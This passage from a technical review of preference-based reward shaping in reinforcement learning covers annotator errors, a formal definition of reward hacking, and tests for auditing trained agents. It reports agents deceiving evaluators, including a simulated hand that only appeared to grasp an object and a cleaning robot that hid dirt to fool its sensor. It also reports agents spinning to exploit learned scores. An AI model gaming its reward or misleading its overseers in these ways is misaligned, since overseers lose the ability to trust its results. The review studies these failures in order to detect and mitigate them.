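In simulation, with a path planner giving the feedback, the agent hardly learned without guidance but learned the task with 350 to 500 relative labels. It needed almost ten times as many labels when they only marked an action as good or bad, and only 50 to 100 demonstrations of the right action. However, a simple rule of walking towards the goal guided the agent about as well as the demonstrations did. The obstacle layouts were therefore probably not very deceptive, and the results don't show how well relative feedback works when the correct route first leads away from the goal.

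Schiavi and colleagues then gave 500 labels themselves in less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per label. They trained a policy in simulation with these labels and ran it on a real ANYmal robot. The robot got through several obstacle courses with few collisions and some minor scrapes, but they don't give a success rate for these trials.

### Human choices in evolutionary robotics

People used interactive evolution to help robots out of local optima before researchers combined comparisons with deep networks. In this method, a program randomly varies robot controllers, and a person watches the resulting behaviours and selects which ones to build on. A person who sees all of the small maze can keep a controller that climbs the left-hand corridor, even though a distance score would discard it.

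People tire long before evolution finishes. To address this, Hornby and Bongard (2012) developed The Approximate User, a program that models the person's preferences during the session and uses that model to guide the search. It is an early method related to the preference score.

A person can also only choose among behaviours the program has already produced, so choosing doesn't help if every controller on the screen walks into the obstacle. In *Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control*, Celis, Hornby and Bongard (2013) therefore let the user demonstrate a solution. Demonstrating is more tiring than choosing, so the system keeps each demonstration and reuses it, as they explain in *Avoiding Local Optima with User Demonstrations*.

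Novelty search, which selects controllers for doing something new, is another way to get better candidates. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), the user picks interesting behaviours and can ask the program to fill the next generation with novel descendants of them. This found solutions significantly faster than novelty search alone, and with simpler controllers. *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) also suggests that human insight can complement novelty search. The user provides the direction that novelty search lacks and, when tired, doesn't have to wait as long for varied candidates.

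### Where the annotator's mistakes end up

In HuGE and the training phase of CueLearner, annotator errors don't affect the final objective. HuGE's policy learns to reach whatever goal it is given, and CueLearner's agent learns from the task reward, with no guidance in later episodes. The errors can still give either agent poor experience to learn from.

In CueLearner, Schiavi and colleagues also kept the guidance on after training, using the same kind of feedback model to correct a finished policy while the robot was running. This worked well for a simple preference. With about 500 labels, the robot passed obstacles on the requested side 96% of the time, and its success rate was 83%, compared with 80% before. But when they moved the robot to a building with doorways and narrow corridors and allowed corrections of up to 180 degrees, success fell from 68% to 61% and collisions rose from 4%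 to 21%. A path planner allowed equally large corrections raised success to 93%, so the harm came from errors in the learned corrections. Without further training, the robot could not unlearn them.

SENIOR, the method of Ni and colleagues, fades out its bonus for visiting preferred places. But the agent trains on the learned preference score throughout, so any error in the score remains in the objective after the bonus has gone. The Approximate User carries a similar risk, because the model of the user determines which controllers survive. In interactive evolution more generally, the person's mistakes only delay the search if it ends when a robot passes a test of the task, but they can determine the result if it ends when the person is satisfied.

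LOPE keeps the task reward, but annotator errors can still affect the policy because the guidance update continues to change it until the end of training. A simple change would be to switch off the guidance update once the agent succeeds regularly. The grid experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since the reward update made successes repeatable. But Wang and colleagues only tested training without guidance from the start, so we don't know whether an agent that had already learned a route would keep it once guidance stopped.

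## Errors in the comparisons that change what the agent pursues

An annotator's mistakes do the most harm when they change which policy is best. If an annotator keeps preferring attempts at the small maze that end in the dead end, adding the resulting score to the task reward at every step can make waiting there the best policy. Using the same score as a potential can only misdirect exploration.

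Random mistakes partly cancel out as answers accumulate. The errors below are more dangerous because they favour the same wrong behaviour again and again.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem for a pair of rewards, usually the true reward and a proxy that the agent trains on. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its average return under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

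J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

In one published example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because it then never reverses the true ranking, although it sometimes ties outcomes that the true reward ranks differently.

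This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also act at random, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

For a bonus, the two rewards are the task reward alone and the task reward plus the bonus. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Most other bonuses fail, including some that don't change which policy is best. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for every step that ends in the dead end. With γ at 0.95, the return is 0.17 for waiting there and 0.57 for going straight to the exit, so the exit is still best. But an agent that dawdles on the correct route may have a return of only 0.10. Dawdling is then better than waiting under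 the task reward but worse under the sum, so the pair is hackable.

Passing the test therefore guarantees that the bonus hasn't changed the objective, but after a failure the designer only knows that more calculation is needed. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

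The definition also assumes that the task reward is correct. If people want a robot to stay out of a region that the task reward ignores, a bonus can pass the test while the robot still drives through it. The definition doesn't cover failures of learning either, so an agent that stays in the dead end because it has never found the exit does not count as hacking the reward.

### Annotators who can't see enough

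An annotator can reason correctly and still prefer an attempt that ends in a dead end. Suppose the annotator can't see whether a wall separates the dead end from the exit, and judges each attempt by the best return available from where it stopped. Attempt A stopped in the dead end, which is 2 steps from the exit if there is an open passage (a return of 0.95) and 16 steps if there is a wall (0.46). Attempt B stopped on the correct route, 8 steps from the exit (0.70). The annotator prefers A if they think the chance of a passage is above 48%. Asking more people with the same view would not correct the mistake.

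Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse annotators of this kind. They assume that annotators form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and tend to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. An agent that trains on the resulting score learns to make its attempts look good. If its best policy under that score is not truly optimal, Lang and colleagues prove that the policy must show at least one of two faults, provided the same state always looks the same to the annotator:

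- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better than the truly optimal one, and annotators overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification.** The policy gives up true return so that annotators underestimate it less. A robot arm that keeps turning its gripper towards the camera, to show that it still holds the object, would be an example.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case of deceptive inflation in a robot. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people comparing the clips approved. The researchers added thick white lines to help people judge depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no success rates.

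In a simulator, designers can also remove the robot from the picture. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) makes the arm transparent during training and uses a camera position that shows the object more clearly, so a hand in front of the object can't mislead the VLM that compares the attempts. With a real arm, designers would need a second camera instead. The paper also uses tasks whose completion is easy to see, such as opening a drawer, so its results provide little evidence about tasks in which the important contact is hidden.

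Another remedy is to include the annotator's limited view in the model that predicts their answers. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated annotator who reads the log of a software installation. The agent can suppress error messages, or produce long logs to prove that it did the work. In four test cases, the standard method never learned the optimal policy. Modelling the annotator's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produced the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal which the annotator would want, and the only solution in such a case is to show the annotator more.

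*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a controlled example of concealment. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward comes from a simple sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, not from human comparisons, but hiding dirt misleads the sensor as it would mislead an annotator looking at a photograph of the floor. Over 20 random layouts, a handwritten policy that hid the dirt averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered no dirt to the bin. An honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

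One agent learned from the sensor's reward plus a potential that guided it towards dirt and then towards the bin. It ended with a reading of 23, two hidden patches and no deliveries. The theorem still held, but adding a potential can't correct a flawed reward, because it preserves that reward's optimal policies, which here included hiding dirt.

Osei then trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for hiding dirt or for still carrying some when the episode ended. This agent also reached a reading of 23, but it hid nothing and delivered two patches. The penalty may not fully explain the difference, because this agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's results moved back towards those of the first agent.

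Osei proves that the rise in the sensor reading equals the number of patches delivered plus the number hidden or left in the robot's grip. If a strict limit allowed at most K patches to be hidden or left in the grip, the number delivered would be at least the rise minus K. A rise of K or less could still be entirely fake, and Osei didn't train an agent under such a limit. The published figures also need caution. Osei reports that the penalized agent abandoned no dirt, yet its total cost of 1 with nothing hidden implies that it ended the episode carrying a patch. Both agents started with the same amount of dirt and finished at 23, but the reported rises are 2 and 3. A more basic limit of the remedy is that the designer must know every way of fooling the sensor to penalize it.

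### Praise that creates loops or changes its meaning

People who teach with praise usually mean that an action was right, but a learning algorithm treats the praise as reward to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual animal and found that their feedback fitted better as comments on actions than as reward to accumulate. An agent that maximizes such feedback can gain reward by repeatedly leaving the path and returning to it, if the praise for returning outweighs the punishment for leaving.

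Comparisons can create the same loop. Suppose annotators compare single steps in the maze. They prefer a step forward to standing still 90% of the time, but prefer standing still to a step back only 70% of the time, because some of them assume the agent is backing up for a good reason. If standing still scores 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives a step forward a score of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 and a step back a score of −ln(0.7 / 0.3) = −0.85. Because the annotators agreed more about steps forward than about steps back, each round trip earns 1.35 before discounting, even though none of them wanted the agent to walk back and forth.

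The safest remedy is to ask which of two states is better and fit a potential function to the answers. Bonuses collected in a loop then can't change which policy is best. This method loses information about how the agent moved, such as whether it scraped a wall.

A trainer's standards can also shift during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on the learner's current policy. Suppose an agent in the maze goes up from the start half the time and right the other half, and makes no other mistakes. Its return is 0.57 when it goes up and 0.51 when it wastes two steps on the right-hand corridor, so going up is 0.03 better than its average of 0.54. Once it goes up nine times in ten, that difference shrinks to 0.006. A trainer who judges by improvement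 will hardly praise the move any more, although it is as good as before.

A program that stores this feedback as a fixed reward will learn that going up has become less valuable. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead treats each piece of feedback as a comparison of the action with the current policy, and adjusts the policy accordingly. They used it to train a physical robot in several behaviours. However, COACH is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, and it doesn't produce a lasting score that could serve as a bonus.

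Shifting standards affect comparisons less, since an annotator judges both clips at the same time. But an annotator who considers what the agent will probably do next may still reverse an answer when the policy changes.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses no human comparisons, but it is a controlled study of bonuses that reward activity instead of completion. A language model wrote the bonuses, and Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in them. One was "reward flooding", as in the bonus for every forward step that taught an agent to walk in circles. The other was a mistake about the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action.

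To fix this, they trained briefly with each bonus, then returned the code and results to the language model with a diagnosis. The diagnosis included a warning of possible reward hacking if the average training reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%. On the larger key-and-door task, success rose from 58.3% with the model's first attempt to 97.6% after up to three revisions.

Much of this gain probably came from telling the model about common mistakes rather than from diagnosing its own. Revisions based only on the numerical results reached 68.6%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised that to 87.6%, although these differences are uncertain with ten runs each. In a later test where the first attempt also had the list and full instructions, revision produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six combinations of model and task.

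The warning can also make the reward worse. The running tasks had no success criterion, so the program recorded success as zero and gave the warning every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. High training reward with low success is therefore a reason to watch the agent, but not enough to justify rewriting its bonus automatically.

### Scores that follow the wrong feature

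A learned score can predict nearly every answer correctly by using something that merely accompanies success. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three simulated robot arms. A scripted annotator used the true reward to rank 52,326 pairs of attempts without error. The attempts came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. New agents then trained for a million steps each on the learned score alone.

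| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned score | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned score was higher for the failed agents than for the successful ones on all three tasks, averaging 45.0 versus 3.4 on the reaching task. The failed agents therefore hadn't simply got stuck while learning.

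In the feeding task, most recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The model's inputs included the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was negative on one side and positive on the other. The score rose as the spoon moved in one direction, even past the mouth. This worked for nearly all the recorded attempts, but it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

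One remedy is to remove inputs irrelevant to the task. The reaching agent did much better without joint angles and speeds. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the score depends on. Removing too much makes performance worse, and when the model couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought a spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. An agent given the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the model needed that information to learn the score, even though the agent didn't need it to do the task.

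Adding a useful input can also help. The scratching agent improved greatly when the model's input included whether a proper scratch had occurred. But a designer who can detect that event already has something close to a task reward.

Wrong answers made the problem worse without lowering the score's accuracy on new pairs, which is the usual test. With an annotator that was inconsistent on close calls, about 3% of the labels were wrong, and the policies became far worse. Some scores with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Müller and Kudenko tried a loss function that limits the effect of any single wrong label, but it didn't improve their results.

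An agent may also confuse features even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Scoring a correct attempt with the training reward, as in the test for deception, shows whether the preference score caused the error.

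### States that nobody compared

Accuracy on new pairs measures how well the score works on attempts like those it was fitted to. A learning agent soon stops producing such attempts, because it looks for whatever scores highest.

In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed and high reward occurred together slightly more often than chance in the recorded attempts, so the score rose slightly with speed. Suppose reaching the target scores 1 and each unit of speed adds 0.1. If the recorded speeds go up to 2, speed adds at most 0.2 and rarely changes a ranking. But an arm that spins at a speed of 50 gets 5 at every step, which is more than the 1 for reaching the target.

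A larger score model doesn't necessarily help. Tien and colleagues measured how far the scores learned by a larger and a smaller model were from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger model's score was slightly closer on the recorded attempts (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further away on the states the trained agents later visited (0.71 compared with 0.60).

The usual remedy is to keep asking for comparisons as the behaviour changes. The best evidence for this is Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which failed when all its comparisons came from the start of training. But Tien and colleagues also tried this remedy for 50 rounds, each time ranking ten new attempts against one another and against the old ones. The policy remained poor even though the score remained accurate on test pairs. They describe this test as preliminary, so it shows that fresh comparisons can fail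 but not how often.

They also tried penalizing the agent for leaving the range of the recorded attempts. A second network estimated how unfamiliar each step was, and they subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network too. That network was fixed before the agent's training, so one that keeps learning during training might do better.

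More comparisons improved the score for a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the poorly trained agent scored higher than the expert. With 52,326, the expert correctly scored higher, by 816 to 191. The agent trained on this improved score still ran badly, but because of the learning algorithm rather than the score.

None of these agents received a task reward, so the experiments show what happens when a faulty score is the whole objective. Adding a task reward to the score would help only if the reward outweighed the score, and a score of 5 per step for spinning would far exceed a single reward of 1.

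### What a potential fixes and what it leaves

Using the score as a potential limits how much bonus the arm can earn by spinning. If the program passes the score through a sigmoid with a maximum of 0.9, a score of 5 gives a potential of 0.89. Speeding up from a standstill earns less than that, and with γ at 0.95 the agent then loses about 0.045 for every further step of spinning. Reaching the target is still the best policy. The best policy also stays the same when the annotator mistakes a blocked passage for an open one, or when the score counts moving behind a patient's head as progress, provided the task reward is correct and the program sets the potential to zero wherever an episode truly ends.

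These errors can still misdirect exploration. The arm receives its bonus for speeding up before it has any experience of the target, and an agent that never reaches the target gets no task reward to correct the score. Loops that collect the bonus repeatedly are easier to fix, because the agent follows them only for that bonus, and potential-based shaping cancels it.

Müller and Kudenko's experiments and LOPE's both included runs with wrong labels, but neither used an annotator who judged most attempts correctly while always misjudging the same dead end. They therefore don't show how long such an annotator could delay learning.

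## Testing whether the agent still does the task

The training reward includes the bonus, so it can rise even if the agent isn't getting better at its task. The experimenter needs a separate measure of success. In the small maze, this could be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the exit within 100 steps, with random exploration switched off. The experimenter should choose the measure before training begins and not use it for any training decision, such as when to fade the bonus.

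### Checking the score before training

Some faults in the score can be found before any agent trains on it. The simplest check is to set some comparisons aside, fit the score to the rest, and count how many of the unused pairs it puts in the annotator's order. It is best to set aside whole attempts, because clips from one attempt look alike and a score can do well on pairs that closely resemble those it was fitted to. If the score gets 80 of 100 unused pairs right, its true accuracy is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

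The annotator's consistency limits how high the accuracy can go. If each answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, even a perfect score will match only 92% of the answers. Showing the annotator some pairs twice helps estimate this limit, because an annotator with this error rate would repeat their own answer about 85% of the time.

Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a score, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the score will train the agent well. This is because accuracy counts every pair of attempts equally, while training depends most on which attempts score highest. Suppose an annotator ranks 20 maze attempts, which gives 190 pairs. The score puts 19 of the attempts in the same order as the annotator, but it ranks first the attempt the annotator ranked last, in which the agent waits in the dead end. Only 19 pairs are wrong, so the accuracy is 90%. An agent trained on this score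 will still learn to wait in the dead end, because that scores highest.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of rank agreement called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of attempts with the ranking by total reward:

agreement = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. In the example with 20 attempts, it is (171 − 19) / 190 = 0.80.

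When rewards are sparse, the coefficient can be nearly the same for a task reward that orders no pair wrongly and a score that ranks a failure above a success. Suppose a person ranks one successful attempt above three failures, and ranks the failures by how far they got. The task reward puts the success first and ties the failures, so P and X are both 3 and the agreement is 0.71. A score that ranks the best failure above the success, but gets the other five pairs right, has an agreement of 0.67.

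The coefficient can also compare policies whose outcomes vary. In an example from the same paper, a car's reward is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The reward ranks these three outcomes sensibly, so comparing single drives would reveal no fault. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, compared with 0 for parking, and most people would rather stay parked. When this policy is ranked with the three outcomes, the reward agrees with human preferences on five of six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. If the car has no safer way to drive, an agent trained on this reward will drive anyway and crash once in ten trips. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 to make parking the better choice.

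Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the coefficient unchanged, as long as the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states and the task has no time limit. This helps when checking an objective, because a harmless bonus doesn't affect the result, but it also prevents the coefficient from detecting a potential that leads exploration into the dead end. To check a potential, the experimenter should compare its values with people's ranking of states.

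Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking attempts that show different behavior, and they collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, coefficients computed from 12 attempts correlated highly with those computed from 1,200.

They then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which the agent has to find food and water. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, which also determined the right answers. The study therefore shows that the coefficient is easier to use than a reward formula, but not how well it works with a real person's ranking.

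A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements from one of its authors, who compared 148 pairs of clips from a simulated moon landing. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. The groups had only six and five people, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The paper also turns the coefficient into a loss function for learning a score, but a score trained that way needs a separate set of comparisons to check it.

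### Testing the trained agent

These six tests cover most of the ways a bonus can go wrong.

1. **Plot success beside the bonus.** At regular intervals, freeze the policy, run it without exploration, and record success, task return and bonus separately. If the bonus rises while success falls, the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing. If both stay near zero, the bonus may be too weak to guide it. The plot can't show why the curves separate, and it only covers what the success measure counts. A robot that reaches its goal through a forbidden region still counts as successful.

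2. **Run three controls.** Train agents with no bonus, with a random score, and with a hand-written bonus. For the random score, shuffle the annotator's answers and fit the same model to them, with the same scale and weight. If this bonus helps as much as the real one, the comparisons aren't what helped. The hand-written bonus shows whether they add anything to what a programmer already knows, which LOPE's experiments left open. All the agents need the same budget of training steps and the same amount of tuning. If every agent fails, the controls don't show whether the score is bad or the task is too hard.

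3. **Remove the bonus and continue training.** The program must also remove it from stored experience, or the agent will keep learning from it. Expect a short dip while the agent's value estimates adjust. If success then stays high, the agent no longer depends on the bonus. If a low success rate recovers, the bonus was holding the agent back. If it stays low, the test is inconclusive, because an agent in the dead end may never meet the task reward that would draw it out.

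4. **Watch the failures with the highest scores.** Sort the failed episodes by bonus and watch the top ten. It also helps to calculate how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues used this check to trace their robot arm's spinning to the score's dependence on speed. Watching won't reveal a failure that looks like success, so use a different camera from the annotator's, or the simulator's own record.

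5. **Repeat with new annotators.** Collect fresh comparisons from other people, fit a new score and train new agents. A large change in success means that the first result depended on who answered. Similar results don't rule out a shared mistake, especially if everyone had the same instructions and the same view.

6. **Change the maze.** Move the exit, or open the wall between it and the dead end. Running the finished policy there tests what the agent learned, while training a new agent there with the old score tests the score. The first test is fair only if the agent can observe the change. In CoinRun, moving the coin to the left would separate agents that learned to fetch it from agents that learned to run right. An agent trained on the task reward alone should take the same test, since it can make the same mistake.

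The budget in the second test is easy to get wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues gave their method of revising language-model rewards up to 4,500 training episodes, but gave the other methods 3,000. They therefore added a control with as many episodes and the same four language-model calls as their method, and its results were competitive. Without this control, readers might have credited the revisions with all of the improvement.

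### A worked audit

The following figures are invented. An experimenter trains an agent in a maze with a preference score added at every step, and tests it for 100 episodes at each of three checkpoints. The last column gives the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a success rate p over n episodes is √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Training steps | Average bonus per episode | Success | 95% range |
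|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 | 30% | 21–39% |
| 200,000 | 25 | 62% | 52–72% |
| 300,000 | 41 | 18% | 10–26% |

Success fell by 44 points (plus or minus about 12) between the last two checkpoints, so chance in the test episodes can't explain the difference. The drop from 30% to 18% is less certain, with a range from almost zero to 24 points.

The experimenter should keep the checkpoint from 200,000 steps and test it on another 100 episodes before reporting its success rate, because the best of several results is partly luck.

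These ranges account only for chance variation between test episodes, and another training run might not collapse at all. Without a bonus, Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 64.4% success on a small grid task over ten runs, with a spread of 23.7 points. The experimenter therefore needs several training runs before concluding that the bonus usually causes the collapse.

Splitting the bonus by outcome also helps. Suppose that at 300,000 steps, the bonus averages 15 in successful episodes and 46.7 in failed ones, which together give the 41 in the table. A failed episode would then earn about three times as much bonus as a successful one, probably because it lasts longer. If the bonus was supposed to be potential-based, the table already suggests a bug, because the discounted total should hardly depend on the policy.

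The next test checks whether the bonus has moved the optimum or the agent has failed to learn. The experimenter freezes the latest score and, as in the test for deception, compares the final agent with a reference policy on the full discounted training reward. The reference policy can be a path planner that always reaches the exit. If the planner earns more than the agent, the agent has probably failed to learn. If it earns less, the bonus has probably moved the optimum, and the experimenter should reduce the bonus's weight or turn the score into a potential.

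Using one frozen score matters because new comparisons may have changed the score between checkpoints, which would put the 25 and the 41 on different scales. A low score for the planner doesn't prove that the optimal policy fails, because an agent might earn even more by waiting in the dead end for most of the episode and then leaving in time to reach the exit. The experimenter can script and score that policy too.

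### Scripted annotators that make mistakes

Most published tests use scripted annotators, even when the method is meant for people. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, explain that this saves the time and expense of studies with people. A scripted annotator that never errs is unrealistic, however, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with imperfect ones. Each of them compares the total true reward of two clips, but five differ from the perfect annotator in one way:

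| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the odds from the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are too low |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

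The Myopic annotator represents a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PEBBLE and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. They measured success for the arms and return for the walking robots, divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Both methods often did poorly when the annotator gave wrong answers, as Mistake and Stoc do. Assuming some random error when fitting the score, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only marginally.

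On the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal annotators, which could decline to pick a winner, led to better results than the annotator that always picked one. This further supports accepting "no preference" as an answer.

Lee and colleagues left out sparse rewards because they make exploration harder, so we can learn little about mazes from their results. Their scripted annotators also wouldn't work well with the small maze's task reward. Two failed clips both have a total reward of 0, and the perfect annotator is defined to choose the second clip in a tie. The Skip and Equal annotators wouldn't help early on. Their thresholds are a fraction of the agent's average return, so while that return is zero, Skip never declines to choose and Equal never calls a tie. A scripted annotator for a maze therefore needs a measure of progress separate from the task reward.

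Random errors also average out, unlike a person's consistent mistakes. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still relies on this kind of noise. It simulates several users with different priorities, then changes 16% or 28% of their answers using B-Pref's procedure.

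### Evidence from real annotators

Much of the evidence from human annotators is based on recorded attempts. Annotators compare clips from a fixed collection, a model learns a score from their answers, and an agent trains on the recordings without acting in the environment. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 12 tasks, including four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. It compared a standard score, which rates each step on its own, with one that also depends on earlier steps and gives some moments more weight. The table shows average results over eight runs, as success rates for the robot-arm tasks and normalised scores for the rest.

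| Tasks | Trained on the task reward | Standard score | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Four walking and hopping tasks | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

With the same human answers, the standard score did much worse in the mazes than on the robot arm. One explanation is that progress in a maze depends on where the robot has already been. But the maze results should be treated with caution, because An, Lee and colleagues (2023) excluded these mazes from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* because of what they called a crucial bug in the environment. The walking and hopping results would be more convincing with a constant-reward control, since Shin and colleagues found that an agent could learn from some hopping recordings without useful rewards.

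These collections of human answers are small. Rajaram and colleagues reused several of them and report 500 pairs for two of the walking and hopping tasks and 100 for each of the others. B-Pref, by comparison, allowed up to 20,000 scripted answers for a robot-arm task. The human annotators were domain experts who judged by criteria from the researchers, such as whether the robot kept its balance, so their answers don't show what people would prefer without those criteria.

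In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected answers from crowd workers instead. Their data covers 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps of recorded behaviour, and agents trained on it did about as well as those trained on carefully designed rewards. They filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones, so an experimenter who uses raw answers should expect more noise. They also note that Kim and colleagues found that human and scripted answers often disagreed, which may make scripted results misleading.

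Recordings can't show what happens when an agent discovers a new way to exploit the score, because annotators never judge that agent's own attempts. Testing this requires people to answer while the agent trains. Existing studies that do this are small or use few answers per person. Muslimani and Taylor's study had 16 participants, and Torne and colleagues' kitchen task had 109 people who gave about 25 answers each.

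An experimenter who can't run a full human study can still ask people to judge a sample of the pairs that the scripted annotator judged. Suppose they disagree with the script on 24 of 200 pairs. If the disagreements are spread evenly, adding 12% random error to the scripted answers is a reasonable simulation of human answers. If 20 of the 24 involve the dead end, random error would understate the problem, and the experimenter should instead script an annotator that makes the same mistake about the dead end every time.
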